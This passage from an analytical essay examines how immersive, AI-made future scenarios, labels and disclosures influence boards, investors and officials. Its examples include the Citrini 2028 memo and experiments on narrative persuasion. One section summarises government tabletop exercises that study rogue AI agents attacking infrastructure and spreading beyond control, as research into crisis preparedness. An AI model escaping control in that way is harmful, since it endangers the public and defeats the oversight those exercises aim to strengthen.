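That headline overstates the result. In the published regression, when the private provider was better, councillors who most strongly supported private provision had a 77 per cent chance of answering correctly with one row of figures and a 92 per cent chance with five. For the strongest supporters of public provision, the chance fell from 50 per cent to 42, though that drop may well be random. The extra figures mostly helped the councillors who liked what they showed. Dahlmann and Petersen believe that evidence changes politicians' attitudes over a longer period.

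The freight company's directors will already have views about unions and automation. Replacing the bulletin with a spreadsheet would remove the music and the crane operator but not those views. The schools experiment suggests a simple remedy for some decisions, which is to let people compare the figures before they learn which option is which. That would be hard to arrange for a port, because the directors would recognise the automated option from its costs.

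### Good news and margins of error

Officials can also read a result correctly and still give it the wrong weight. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, many of them at workshops on evaluating aid programmes. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff.

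Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment. They then saw made-up results from two studies, one of which was well above or well below what they had expected. Some saw a wide margin of error, some a narrow one and some none. They then assigned probabilities again. Someone following Bayes' rule would respond equally to good and bad surprises, and much less to imprecise results than to precise ones.

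The participants changed their views more in response to good news than to bad news, and they paid too little attention to the margins of error. Vivalt and Coville estimate that these biases could lead someone to expect almost 10 per cent more benefit than the evidence justified. The range in which people were 95 per cent sure the true effect lay was also 31 per cent too narrow. The researchers found no reliable difference in bias between policymakers and the other groups, but with only about 84 policymakers, they could have missed a moderate one.

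Policymakers started out expecting larger benefits than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite being less familiar with the programmes. Executives who have spent years in one industry know it better than these policymakers knew the programmes. But overconfidence would be a serious weakness in a board watching a film about a technology it has never used.

If directors react in the same way, a bulletin about a thriving automated port might change their minds more than one about a ruined town. This is only a guess, because the participants saw charts rather than scenes. Vivalt and Coville's advice on presentation is easier to apply. People paid more attention to a result's precision when they saw the study's size instead of a margin of error. A caption that reads "based on two ports" may therefore temper a director's confidence more than a range printed under a graph.

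### Why a detailed future seems likelier than it is

A bulletin from 2032 usually gives no probability, so directors have to estimate one themselves, and imagining an event tends to make it seem likelier. People often judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. This usually works in ordinary life because common events tend to be easier to recall than rare ones. But a director who has just watched pickets outside a port in a bulletin will find a strike easy to picture whether or not one is coming, and may overestimate its likelihood. Investors who sold shares after Citrini's fictional memo may have made the same mistake.

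Detail causes a separate error by making a scenario seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because relations could also be suspended without an invasion. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent, while the first group's was 0.14 per cent.

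The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe because it supplied a cause. Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, but a board that sees a single film also has no other version to compare it with.

Suppose the freight company's bulletin tells this story. The union rejects the company's offer, the dockworkers strike, the government declines to step in, shipping lines move to a rival port, and they don't come back. Suppose also that each step has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

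0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17 per cent.

Each of the five scenes is more likely than not to follow from the one before, so nothing on screen looks far-fetched, but the full story has only about a one in six chance of coming true. For the story to have an even chance, each scene would need a probability of about 87 per cent. Adding a sixth scene to make the plot more convincing would make the story even less likely.

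A careless board could also misread this calculation. The 17 per cent is the chance of losing customers in exactly this way, but the company could also lose them through a cyberattack on its cranes or a price war. Directors who dismissed the danger because the film was too specific would make the opposite mistake and underestimate the risk. They need an estimate of the chance of losing the customers by any route, and a film can show only one route at a time.

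### How managers persuade themselves with ChatGPT

Executives can now generate vivid futures themselves, without a strategy team. Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, studied how innovation managers used ChatGPT to develop scenarios. Some delegated the whole task to it, some used it to find information that supported their own thinking, and others used it to confirm what they already believed. Zoccarato and colleagues conclude that whether the tool challenges or reinforces a manager's assumptions depends on how the manager uses it. They don't establish how common each use is, but seeking confirmation is an easy habit to fall into.

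Suppose the chair already believes that automation will provoke a strike and asks a model to describe how the strike unfolds. The model produces an account with dates, quotations from union leaders and a plausible chain of events. Reading it makes her more certain. But the model described a strike because she asked for one, so the account isn't evidence that one will happen. If she had asked for a peaceful transition to automation, the model would have described that just as fluently.

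Her own opinion comes back to her in someone else's words, with details she hadn't thought of, so she may mistake it for a second opinion. If she then presents it to the board, the other directors receive a polished scenario and a sincere recommendation from their chair. Nobody has hidden anything or meant to mislead anyone, so this wouldn't count as manipulation on most accounts, but it may still impair the directors' judgement.

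She could check by asking the model to describe the opposite future in equal detail. If both seem convincing, she has learned that the model writes well and should estimate the odds another way. Asking for the strongest evidence against a strike would be even better, if somebody checks the facts.

Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni, in *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight* (2026), tried to measure how much use of ChatGPT is too much. In September 2023 they gave 252 professionals responsible for decisions about new products a description of a start-up's vacuum cleaner and asked them to propose ways to extend the product. Three of the four groups first imagined the company's future over the next ten years. Of these, one used no AI, one exchanged 5 to 15 messages with ChatGPT, and one exchanged at least 16. Three experts then scored the proposals from 3 to 9 for business potential,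 originality and feasibility.

The group that didn't think about the future averaged 5.10. Those who thought about it unaided averaged 6.25, moderate users of ChatGPT 7.20 and heavy users 5.35. The researchers also treated time spent on the task as a sign of mental effort. Moderate users spent 61 minutes, heavy users 45 and people without AI 34. Heavy users therefore spent less than three minutes per exchange on average, and moderate users at least four. This fits the researchers' explanation that heavy users let the model do their thinking, as do participants' own comments.

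The dividing line of 15 exchanges deserves little weight. Cristofaro and colleagues chose it by looking at a graph of results from 18 doctoral students and junior lecturers. Time is also a doubtful measure of effort, since typing questions and reading answers takes time even when someone isn't thinking hard. The gap between moderate and heavy users is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is remarkably large for such a small change in procedure. At least one test result can't be right as printed, because an F-value of 8.22 would not give a p-value of 0.451 in groups of this size.

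The experiment also scored ideas for a vacuum cleaner, not beliefs about the future. A manager could write an excellent proposal based on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. To find out whether ChatGPT helps people confirm what they already think, researchers would need to choose questions whose answers later become known and record managers' estimates before and after they use it.

### Officials acting out AI crises

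Governments have begun to rehearse AI emergencies in exercises that resemble Dark Winter. In spring 2025 the American research organisation RAND started a series in which players acted as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading round the world.

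Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. Only the last run consisted entirely of people with government experience, so most of the 50 can't represent the people who would make these decisions.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response. If an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted to work with China quickly to stop it from spreading. They thought it would be very hard to do both, and they asked for better ways to trace an attack, tougher infrastructure and a plan written in advance.

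The exercise was meant to produce this list, and the list is useful. Notetakers recorded the questions that divided the players and the capabilities and plans they wished they had. RAND doesn't claim that the players left with better judgement, and the notes couldn't show that they did. The players might have asked for the same things after reading a four-page memo, or before they arrived. The designers had also chosen to focus on loss of control, so the players' wish to be ready for it isn't evidence that loss of control is likely.

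The European exercises had a better sample. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded, to mount cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download it, so the ministers lost their influence over FlowGPT's developer.

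Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Both problems could well occur in a real emergency, and officials who have run into them once may be quicker to fix them. But Shamir and colleagues' summary covers only what came up in discussion and doesn't compare these officials with colleagues who didn't take part.

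*Intelligence Rising* is an older game in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. Nineteen of the other 38 were for university courses, training courses or student groups, four were for AI companies and two were for insurers. The paper's list of games has no category for government, so its lessons for policymakers come largely from games played by other people.

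The record is also thin. The organisers completed their post-game form for only 17 of the 43 games. The article rests mainly on the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, decided during play what the teams' actions led to, and co-wrote the article. They acknowledge all of this.

The facilitators' account of how their own views changed is more revealing. They say that after almost 200 hours of play, their concern about an AI race, and particularly about a direct military conflict, has "grown significantly". They may have learned something real about how rivals behave under pressure. But they had also repeatedly watched imaginary wars break out under rules they had written, which would make war easier to picture even if the rules were wrong. The game's record isn't enough to tell these two explanations apart, and the facilitators probably can't tell them apart either.

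RAND could use a comparison group to test how the exercise affects officials' judgment. It could invite 50 officials and choose half at random to play the exercise, while the rest spend the same two hours reading and discussing a briefing with identical facts. A month later, both groups would face a different crisis on paper. Assessors who didn't know who had played would check whether each official asked for evidence about the attacker before recommending retaliation, and whether they noticed a false claim planted in the intelligence. The officials would also estimate the chances of several real events over the following year, so that researchers could later see whether the players had become more accurate or only more alarmed. With 25 people in each group, the test would reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.8 standard deviations, so RAND would need to combine results from several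 countries to find anything smaller.

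## Does labelling a future as invented protect its audience?

The officials in RAND's exercise knew that nobody had attacked Los Angeles, and the freight company's directors know that a bulletin dated 2032 is invented. Labels are good at correcting what people believe about where a message came from, but they do much less to change how far it persuades them. This lasting persuasion is a problem only if the message persuaded them for bad reasons.

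### Four kinds of disclosure

A strategy team can disclose at least four things about an immersive future.

| What the team discloses | Mistake it can correct | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The future is invented | The document or event is real | How likely the events are, and whether one would cause the next |
| AI made it | A reporter, analyst or dockworker wrote it | Whether it is accurate, and who chose it |
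| Who paid for it | The source has no stake in the vote | Which facts the sponsor left out |
| What the team wants | The session is open-ended exploration | How strongly the material affects the directors |

The first disclosure would ruin version C but does almost nothing for the bulletin, whose date already gives it away.

The second label, which says that a text is AI-generated, is now required by some laws but is probably the least useful to a board. It doesn't show how much care went into a paper, since a person may have checked every line of an AI-generated one and a consultant may have written an unlabelled one carelessly. It does warn directors that polished prose is no longer a sign of effort. Learning that a crane manufacturer paid for the letter is more helpful because it suggests what to look for, such as missing maintenance costs, though the directors still have to find those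 costs themselves.

### A labelled fiction and a falling market

The best-known recent test of the first disclosure came from finance. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini (2026) published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah of the firm LOTUS. It is written as a Citrini memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI. Those workers spend less, so companies cut costs by buying more AI, in a loop with "no natural brake". Software companies default on their loans, and lenders start to worry about the mortgages of people who used to be well paid.

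Citrini labelled the memo very clearly. The subtitle calls it a thought exercise, and the preface includes, in bold, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." The real date appears struck through beside the fictional one. The closing lines remind readers that it is February 2026 and that the loops have not begun. But between these labels, the memo quotes invented headlines attributed to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, and describes the ruin of real companies. The acknowledgements thank people and don't mention AI, so the episode tests a fiction label, not an AI label.

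On Monday 23 February 2026, the S&P 500 fell 1.0 per cent, the Dow Jones 1.7 per cent and the Nasdaq 1.1 per cent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Some companies named in the memo fell much further. Jaupi's *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report* cites figures posted on X that put the losses at about 4.4 per cent for Visa, 6.3 for Mastercard, 7.9 for American Express and 8 for Capital One. DoorDash, ServiceNow and Blackstone, also named in the memo, fell sharply too, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in GoLocalProv's *U.S.: Dow Plummets, It May Have Been Caused By One AI Warning*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

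Some retellings soon dropped the label. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) said the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028, although the article described a scenario. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, called the memo financial fiction in the first sentence but wrote a few paragraphs later that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath" in private lending. Other readers kept the label in mind. Li, in *How to Read "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" as a Leader*, described an inbox full of messages from leaders about the memo and advised them to use it as a stress test.

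Two days after the memo appeared, Flight (2026) replied for the trading firm Citadel Securities in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. He mocked the idea that anyone could infer job losses "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario on Substack. That was unfair, since Citrini had claimed no certainty. His other objections, which Lichtenberg summarises, are better. He pointed out that there were 11 per cent more job adverts for software engineers than a year earlier, and that companies usually adopt new technology slowly at first. He argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power, raising its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. He also argued that demand wouldn't vanish, because the owners of AI would spend, invest or pay tax on the money they saved on wages.

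These objections are about how the memo's economy works, so they apply whether or not the memo is a prediction. A fiction label warns readers that the events may not happen, but not that the loop connecting them may be wrong. Dahlstrom's experiments suggest that readers are especially likely to accept such a claim because the plot depends on it.

### What Citrini disclosed about its interests

The memo does not disclose what its authors owned. It ends with an invitation to subscribe. Citrini sells investment ideas and promises readers that they will "never have to ask 'what's the trade?'" Eleven days before the memo, the firm had told them that investors were moving money out of software and into companies that make physical things, and had recommended some of those companies. A panic about software would have made that advice look good.

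GMT8 Press, a much less established outlet than the others here, reports that Citrini said it had not bet against the companies it named, and that its founder, James van Geelen, said he would never have released the memo for free had he known it could affect the market. Neither remark covers what Shah or LOTUS owned. Investors can also gain from a fall in software shares without betting against them, as the earlier advice shows.

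None of this is evidence of bad faith. Some investors would have read the memo more sceptically if they had known about the earlier advice, while others might have taken the advice as a sign that Citrini believed its own scenario. But they should have been able to make that judgement on the Sunday.

Six days after the memo, van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of 10 to 15 per cent, according to a summary of the Odd Lots podcast interview *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). This was the most useful disclosure because "not a prediction" could mean a chance of 1 per cent or 40 per cent, and investors would value shares very differently in those two cases.

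### Did the memo cause the fall?

The fall coincided with other news. President Trump had announced on the Saturday that he was raising a new temporary tariff from 10 to 15 per cent, and both WTOP and CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) mention tariffs before AI when explaining the fall. On the Monday, Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise software written in COBOL, an old programming language, faster. IBM earns a lot from maintaining such software. Its shares fell nearly 12 per cent, according to TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, and The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) calls this IBM's worst day since 2000.

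Investors were also nervous before the memo existed. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 had fallen 1.6 per cent on 12 February because of similar fears about AI. The day before, Citrini itself had written of software companies that "the threat of a threat was enough to reprice them".

The timing suggests that AI mattered more than tariffs. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on the Monday and briefly rose before AI fears hit software shares and then financial ones. Traders had known about the tariff since Saturday, so most of its effect should have come at the opening. The memo had been out since Sunday afternoon in New York but was still spreading, which could explain a later fall. A later fall would also fit Anthropic's announcement. The fall in card companies' shares is the best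 evidence that the memo had an effect, because a COBOL tool gives investors no obvious reason to sell Mastercard. Tariffs might have given them one, however, by threatening consumer spending.

So the memo probably pushed down the shares of some companies it named, and it may have contributed to the fall in the index. A better test would compare those companies, minute by minute, with similar ones that the memo left out. Even that wouldn't show what the label did, because nobody published an unlabelled version. An essay from earlier that month, Matt Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening*, offers a rough comparison. Shumer presented it as testimony about real life, though Advisor Perspectives' *AI Panic Ignores Important Evidence* (2026) said the essay's 4,783 words contained no concrete evidence of imminent mass job losses. The article also linked the viral reaction to the essay to market turmoil.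 Investors seem to have been about as ready to react to a story they knew was invented as to one presented as true.

The fall doesn't prove that investors were confused, either. In the memo the S&P 500 nears 8,000 and then loses 38 per cent, which takes it to about 4,960. The index stood at around 7,000 in February, so an investor would have lost about 29 per cent. Suppose she became 3.5 percentage points more confident that this would happen. Shares would then be worth about 1 per cent less to her:

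0.035 × 29 per cent = 1.0 per cent

A careful reader who had never considered the risk might reasonably have made that adjustment. The economist Krugman objects in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo "brought no new facts to the table", but people can learn from a sound new argument about old facts. Krugman thinks this argument was unsound, and we can't tell from share prices how many sellers had checked it.

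### The Martian broadcast of 1938

Krugman compares the episode to Welles's *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated in 1940 that about six million people had heard it and that more than a million of them were frightened. He relied on a poll taken several weeks later, after newspapers had widely reported the panic. In a 2013 article for Slate, the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow cite a ratings survey from the night of the broadcast. Only 2 per cent of the 5,000 households surveyed were listening to the play, and nobody described it as news. Pooley and Socolow argue that newspapers exaggerated the panic because radio was taking their advertising.

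The frightened listeners had a false belief about what was happening outside, and hearing a label would have corrected it. Investors who read Citrini's memo knew it was not 2028. The two cases are more alike in how people retold them. As with Clinton and *The Cobra Event*, people tend to repeat the memorable explanation rather than duller ones, such as a new tariff.

### Experiments on labels

Green and Brock presented the same story of the mall stabbing as fact to some readers and as fiction to others. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed readers were or what they believed afterwards. One explanation is that readers expect fiction to be accurate about ordinary life. A novel set in a hospital usually describes hospitals fairly well, so it is reasonable to learn something from it.

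Markus Appel and Barbara Maleckar added a third label in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* (2012). They told some readers that the story was a fake, which its author had made up and passed off as true. The story was about as persuasive when labelled fiction as when labelled fact, but less persuasive when labelled fake. Readers seem to become suspicious when they think somebody tried to fool them, and an honest fiction label gives them no reason to think that.

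AI labels have a similarly small effect on how persuasive policy arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for four proposals that few Americans had firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one argument. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Everyone rated their support for the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after reading the argument.

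The argument raised support by 9.7 points on average. Although 94.6 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, the argument persuaded this group about as much as it persuaded people who saw no label. The difference was 0.1 points, with a margin of error from 1.7 points less persuasive with the label to 2.0 points more. Even a 1.7-point reduction would be less than a fifth of the average effect. The argument was 1.0 point less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Older people may be an exception, since they responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

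The label was mild because it called the AI an expert, and 31 per cent of the group without a label guessed that AI was the author. The arguments were also logical and full of evidence, and Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to weaken personal, human-sounding writing more. The dockworker's letter is that kind of writing. Chu and Liu's readers became less absorbed and more critical when a story carried an AI label.

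Other studies disagree about how large the penalty is. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found arguments with an AI label much less persuasive than identical ones with a human label. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The results probably differ partly because the researchers measured different things, since people can rate a message lower for coming from a machine and still be persuaded by it. The survey also reports that any penalty was minimal when messages matched the reader's personality. If so, the AI label in version D would protect the chair least.

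Deepfakes are the hardest test of labelling, because people should ignore a fabricated confession. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake video of someone admitting to wrongdoing. Warning people that the video was fake helped only partly. Many who believed the warning still relied on the video when judging whether the person was guilty.

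None of these experiments tested the other two disclosures, about who paid and what they want. The nearest evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), in which Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A strategy team that has disclosed that it wants the ports might likewise feel free to make a more one-sided film. Directors can question the team for an hour, though, which the estimators couldn't do with their advisers.

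### Is concealment the whole problem?

A label can change how persuasive something is when its audience is persuaded because they are mistaken about its source, as in version C. A label would also make the letter somewhat less persuasive if directors had thought that a real dockworker wrote it. Labels change little when the content is what persuades people, as in a policy argument or a well-made bulletin.

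This needn't count against the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A good argument is equally good whoever wrote it, so readers who learn that AI wrote it should often stay persuaded. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages by hand, so their readers may have been right not to care about the label. The same goes for an investor who learned from Citrini's memo about a risk she had overlooked.

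Viewers of the deepfake knew that the confession was fabricated, and by then nobody was hiding anything important from them, yet the video still distorted their judgement of the person's guilt. Like Zaire with the baby adverts in Klenk's example, they understood the influence but could not resist it. Either influence can be manipulative even when it is open, or open influence isn't manipulation but can do much of the same damage. Either way, a team that labels its bulletin honestly has avoided deception but is still responsible for the bulletin's effect on the vote.

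Version B shows the gap most clearly, because its label is accurate and the directors believe the label, yet they still have only one story to base their vote on. A second label wouldn't help them much. If the bulletin opened with an estimate of the chance of a strike and the number of past port automations used to make that estimate, the directors would at least have something to question before they voted.

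## Safeguards in organisations, professions and law

A bulletin can still sway the freight company's directors for bad reasons even if it is honestly labelled, so most of the protection has to come from how the board reaches its decision. Professional rules and the law help mainly against outright deception, and much of the law doesn't apply to what happens inside a boardroom.

### A procedure for the port vote

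The board could take six steps. Psychologists have tested some of them on students, but nobody seems to have tested any single step, or the whole sequence, on a company board watching an AI-made film.

| Step | Failure it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directors write down estimates before the session | Forgetting what they thought before the film | 15 minutes |
| The team attaches a sheet of assumptions, sources, tools and sponsors | Hidden interests and unchecked claims | A day or two of staff time |
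| The team gives a rival future equal craft | One story standing in for every outcome | Weeks of research, about $18 of video |
| Someone argues against the story | Viewers who raise few objections | An hour, and some friction |
| Directors write down estimates again | Influence that nobody notices | 15 minutes |
| The board votes a week later | No time to check anything | A week's delay |

The company secretary should run the procedure, because a team that wants the ports built could choose convenient questions or a feeble rival future.

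Before seeing anything, each director privately writes down three numbers: the chance of a long strike if the company automates, the chance of one if it doesn't, and how strongly she leans towards approving the ports, from 0 to 100. She needs both chances because only the difference between them counts against automation. She writes the numbers down because people can misremember their earlier estimates. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A director who comes out of the film expecting a strike may also feel that she always did.

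Scenario planners have a serious objection to this step. In the Oxford method, which Fazer and Unum used, a good scenario is "plausible, not probable", and Ramirez and colleagues hold that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. The rule is sensible while a team is exploring, because it stops people from throwing out a future merely for being unlikely. But a vote to spend €400 million is a bet on some odds, whether or not anyone states them. Suppose, counting only money, that the ports would gain the company €150 million without a long strike and lose it €250 million with one. The company breaks even when

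chance of a long strike = 150 ÷ (150 + 250) = 37.5 per cent.

A director who votes yes on those figures is betting that the chance is below 37.5 per cent. She doesn't need to know whether it is 5 per cent or 15. But if she can't say whether it is above or below 37.5 per cent, she has a good reason to ask for one trial port instead.

The sheet should fit on one page. For the bulletin, it would list the estimated chance of each event in the plot, the number of past port automations behind each estimate, the futures the team discarded, any changes the team made for a particular viewer, and the team's wish for the directors to vote yes. Disclosure alone does little to weaken persuasion, so the sheet helps only if somebody uses it. Two directors could each pick three claims that would change their vote and ask for the original source of each. Fazer went further and had outside experts review its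 scenario descriptions and the underlying data.

Giving the rival future equal craft means giving it the same length, tools and number of drafts. Unum's videos did roughly this, since they included the future its executives already expected. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that explaining a second possible outcome made people's likelihood judgements less biased, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first. This didn't work when people found one of the outcomes implausible. So if the team writes the rival future to be unconvincing, it won't protect decision makers, even if the film is well made.

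More films aren't always better. *Speculative Design and the Future of an Ageing Population* (Voss, Revell and Pickard, 2015) describes three British workshops that used pictures of life in 2040. People who saw a single picture discussed it in more depth but said they would have liked another to compare it with. Those who saw three were tiring by the last. The transport workshop used two versions of the same scene, one under public governance and one under private, so participants could compare them point by point. That design would suit the ports well. Both films would show the same quay and the same crane operator, and only the board's decision would differ. If the films are equally well made, they can still make an unlikely future look as likely as a probable one, which is another reason to put the odds on the sheet.

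The evidence for arguing against the story is better, though it doesn't come from boards. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on capital punishment two studies with opposite results on whether it deters murder. Telling the students to ask whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had come out on the other side largely removed their bias, but telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. A director could likewise ask herself whether the scene in the bulletin would have convinced her if it had ended with the dockworkers accepting the offer.

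Inviting someone who really disagrees is better than appointing a devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that genuine dissent led groups to more and better solutions than role-played dissent did. The dockworkers' union is an obvious candidate, and inviting it would also answer part of the complaint that the people in these futures have no say in them. Its speaker may exaggerate too, so the union should fill in a sheet of its own. Two or three good objections are enough, and asking for a long list can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have gone differently became more convinced it had been inevitable, apparently because ten were so hard to find.

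The second set of estimates shows what the session changed. If a director's estimate of the chance of a strike has risen from 10 per cent to 25, the others can ask which fact changed it and check that fact. If her estimates are the same but her leaning has dropped from 70 to 40, the film has changed how much she cares about something, or just her mood. That may be reasonable, as perhaps she had never thought about what a crane operator of 55 does next. She can say so, and the board can discuss it. One drawback is that people who have committed to a number may defend it when they ought to change it. Keeping the numbers private until the end should help.

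The board should wait a week because checking six claims takes that long. It shouldn't count on the bulletin's influence fading in that time. Much of the influence of a conversation with an AI fades within a month, but a story's influence seems to last longer. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that a fictional story's effect on beliefs had grown two weeks after people read it.

If the ports would save €50 million a year, a week's delay costs about €1 million. A wrong approval could lose €250 million, so the delay pays for itself if it cuts the chance of one by at least 0.4 percentage points. The calculation changes if a seller's offer really expires on Friday, but the board should ask who set that deadline.

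### What strategists and designers already ask of themselves

Parts of this procedure are already ordinary practice. Unum's workshop handed out cards with opposite claims, such as that AI creates skilled jobs and that it destroys jobs, and had groups work out how each could come true. The team also asked its language model for arguments for and against each of the executives' assumptions, with links to sources. These are good habits, but a company in a hurry can skip any of them. The Oxford method is voluntary, and no one checks whether the consultants and companies that adopt it follow it.

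*Ethical Design Fiction* (Jensen and Vistisen, 2017) offers designers a framework written with companies in mind. It distinguishes three attitudes that a film about an invented product can take. An "apathetic" film shows the product working and leaves the audience to notice any problems. A "sympathetic" film shows how the product helps the people who use it, and an "empathetic" film includes the conflicts and difficulties the product might bring. Jensen and Vistisen ask makers to state which attitude they have chosen, and warn that emotional appeal can turn the exercise into a publicity stunt.

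They test this on three corporate films. General Motors' *To New Horizons* (1940) is apathetic. It has no main character, and a soothing voice presents new roads as progress for everyone. Google's film about its smart glasses never addresses whether the wearer's friends know he is recording them. Apple's *Knowledge Navigator*, about a talking digital assistant, does better because things go slightly wrong in it, as when the assistant tells the hero's mother that he is out and she doesn't believe it.

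The framework is useful against advertising disguised as exploration, and it would expose a port film in which nothing breaks down. It is much less useful against version D, because a bulletin full of angry pickets shows plenty of conflict and could pass as empathetic even if the team had chosen the pickets only because the chair fears them. Jensen and Vistisen judge how critical a film is of its product, not whether it is accurate. They tested the framework on three films but not with audiences, and no company has to use it.

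British civil servants have had advice of this kind since 2015, in a report that Voss and colleagues wrote for the government's Foresight project. It isn't official guidance, and the report states that its views aren't government policy. The team told participants that the pictures showed things that might or might not happen, not predictions. Coloured cards then prompted people to say what they liked, what they disliked or found unlikely, how the scene made them feel, and what they or the authorities should change. A board could easily copy this way of separating "how does this make me feel?" from "is this likely?" The cards also brought out disagreement about the serviced tower blocks, which a younger participant thought looked like a prison and a retired one liked the idea of moving into.

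The designers had left people out of the pictures to avoid stereotypes, but every workshop group complained that the streets looked empty and unfriendly, perhaps even under sinister control. Others wondered what the lack of rain in Manchester implied about climate change, but the designers had left it out because rain is hard to draw. Viewers will treat accidental details like these as information about the future, and AI-generated video contains many of them.

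Professional codes add little. Futurists don't need a licence, and membership of bodies such as the Association of Professional Futurists is voluntary. Version C would breach any code that requires honesty, but losing a membership wouldn't stop its makers from working. The Public Relations Society of America is more specific and tells members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent. But it stopped emphasising enforcement in 2000 and reserves expulsion for people whom a court or government agency has already penalised.

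A detailed code would also be hard to write at present. In *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026) reviewed 32 projects that used imagined futures to raise ethical questions. They found little systematic knowledge of how a project's design affects the reflection it produces, and offer their classification as an orientation, not a set of instructions.

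### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act is the law most directly aimed at this problem. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under strict conditions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets these out. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have. The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

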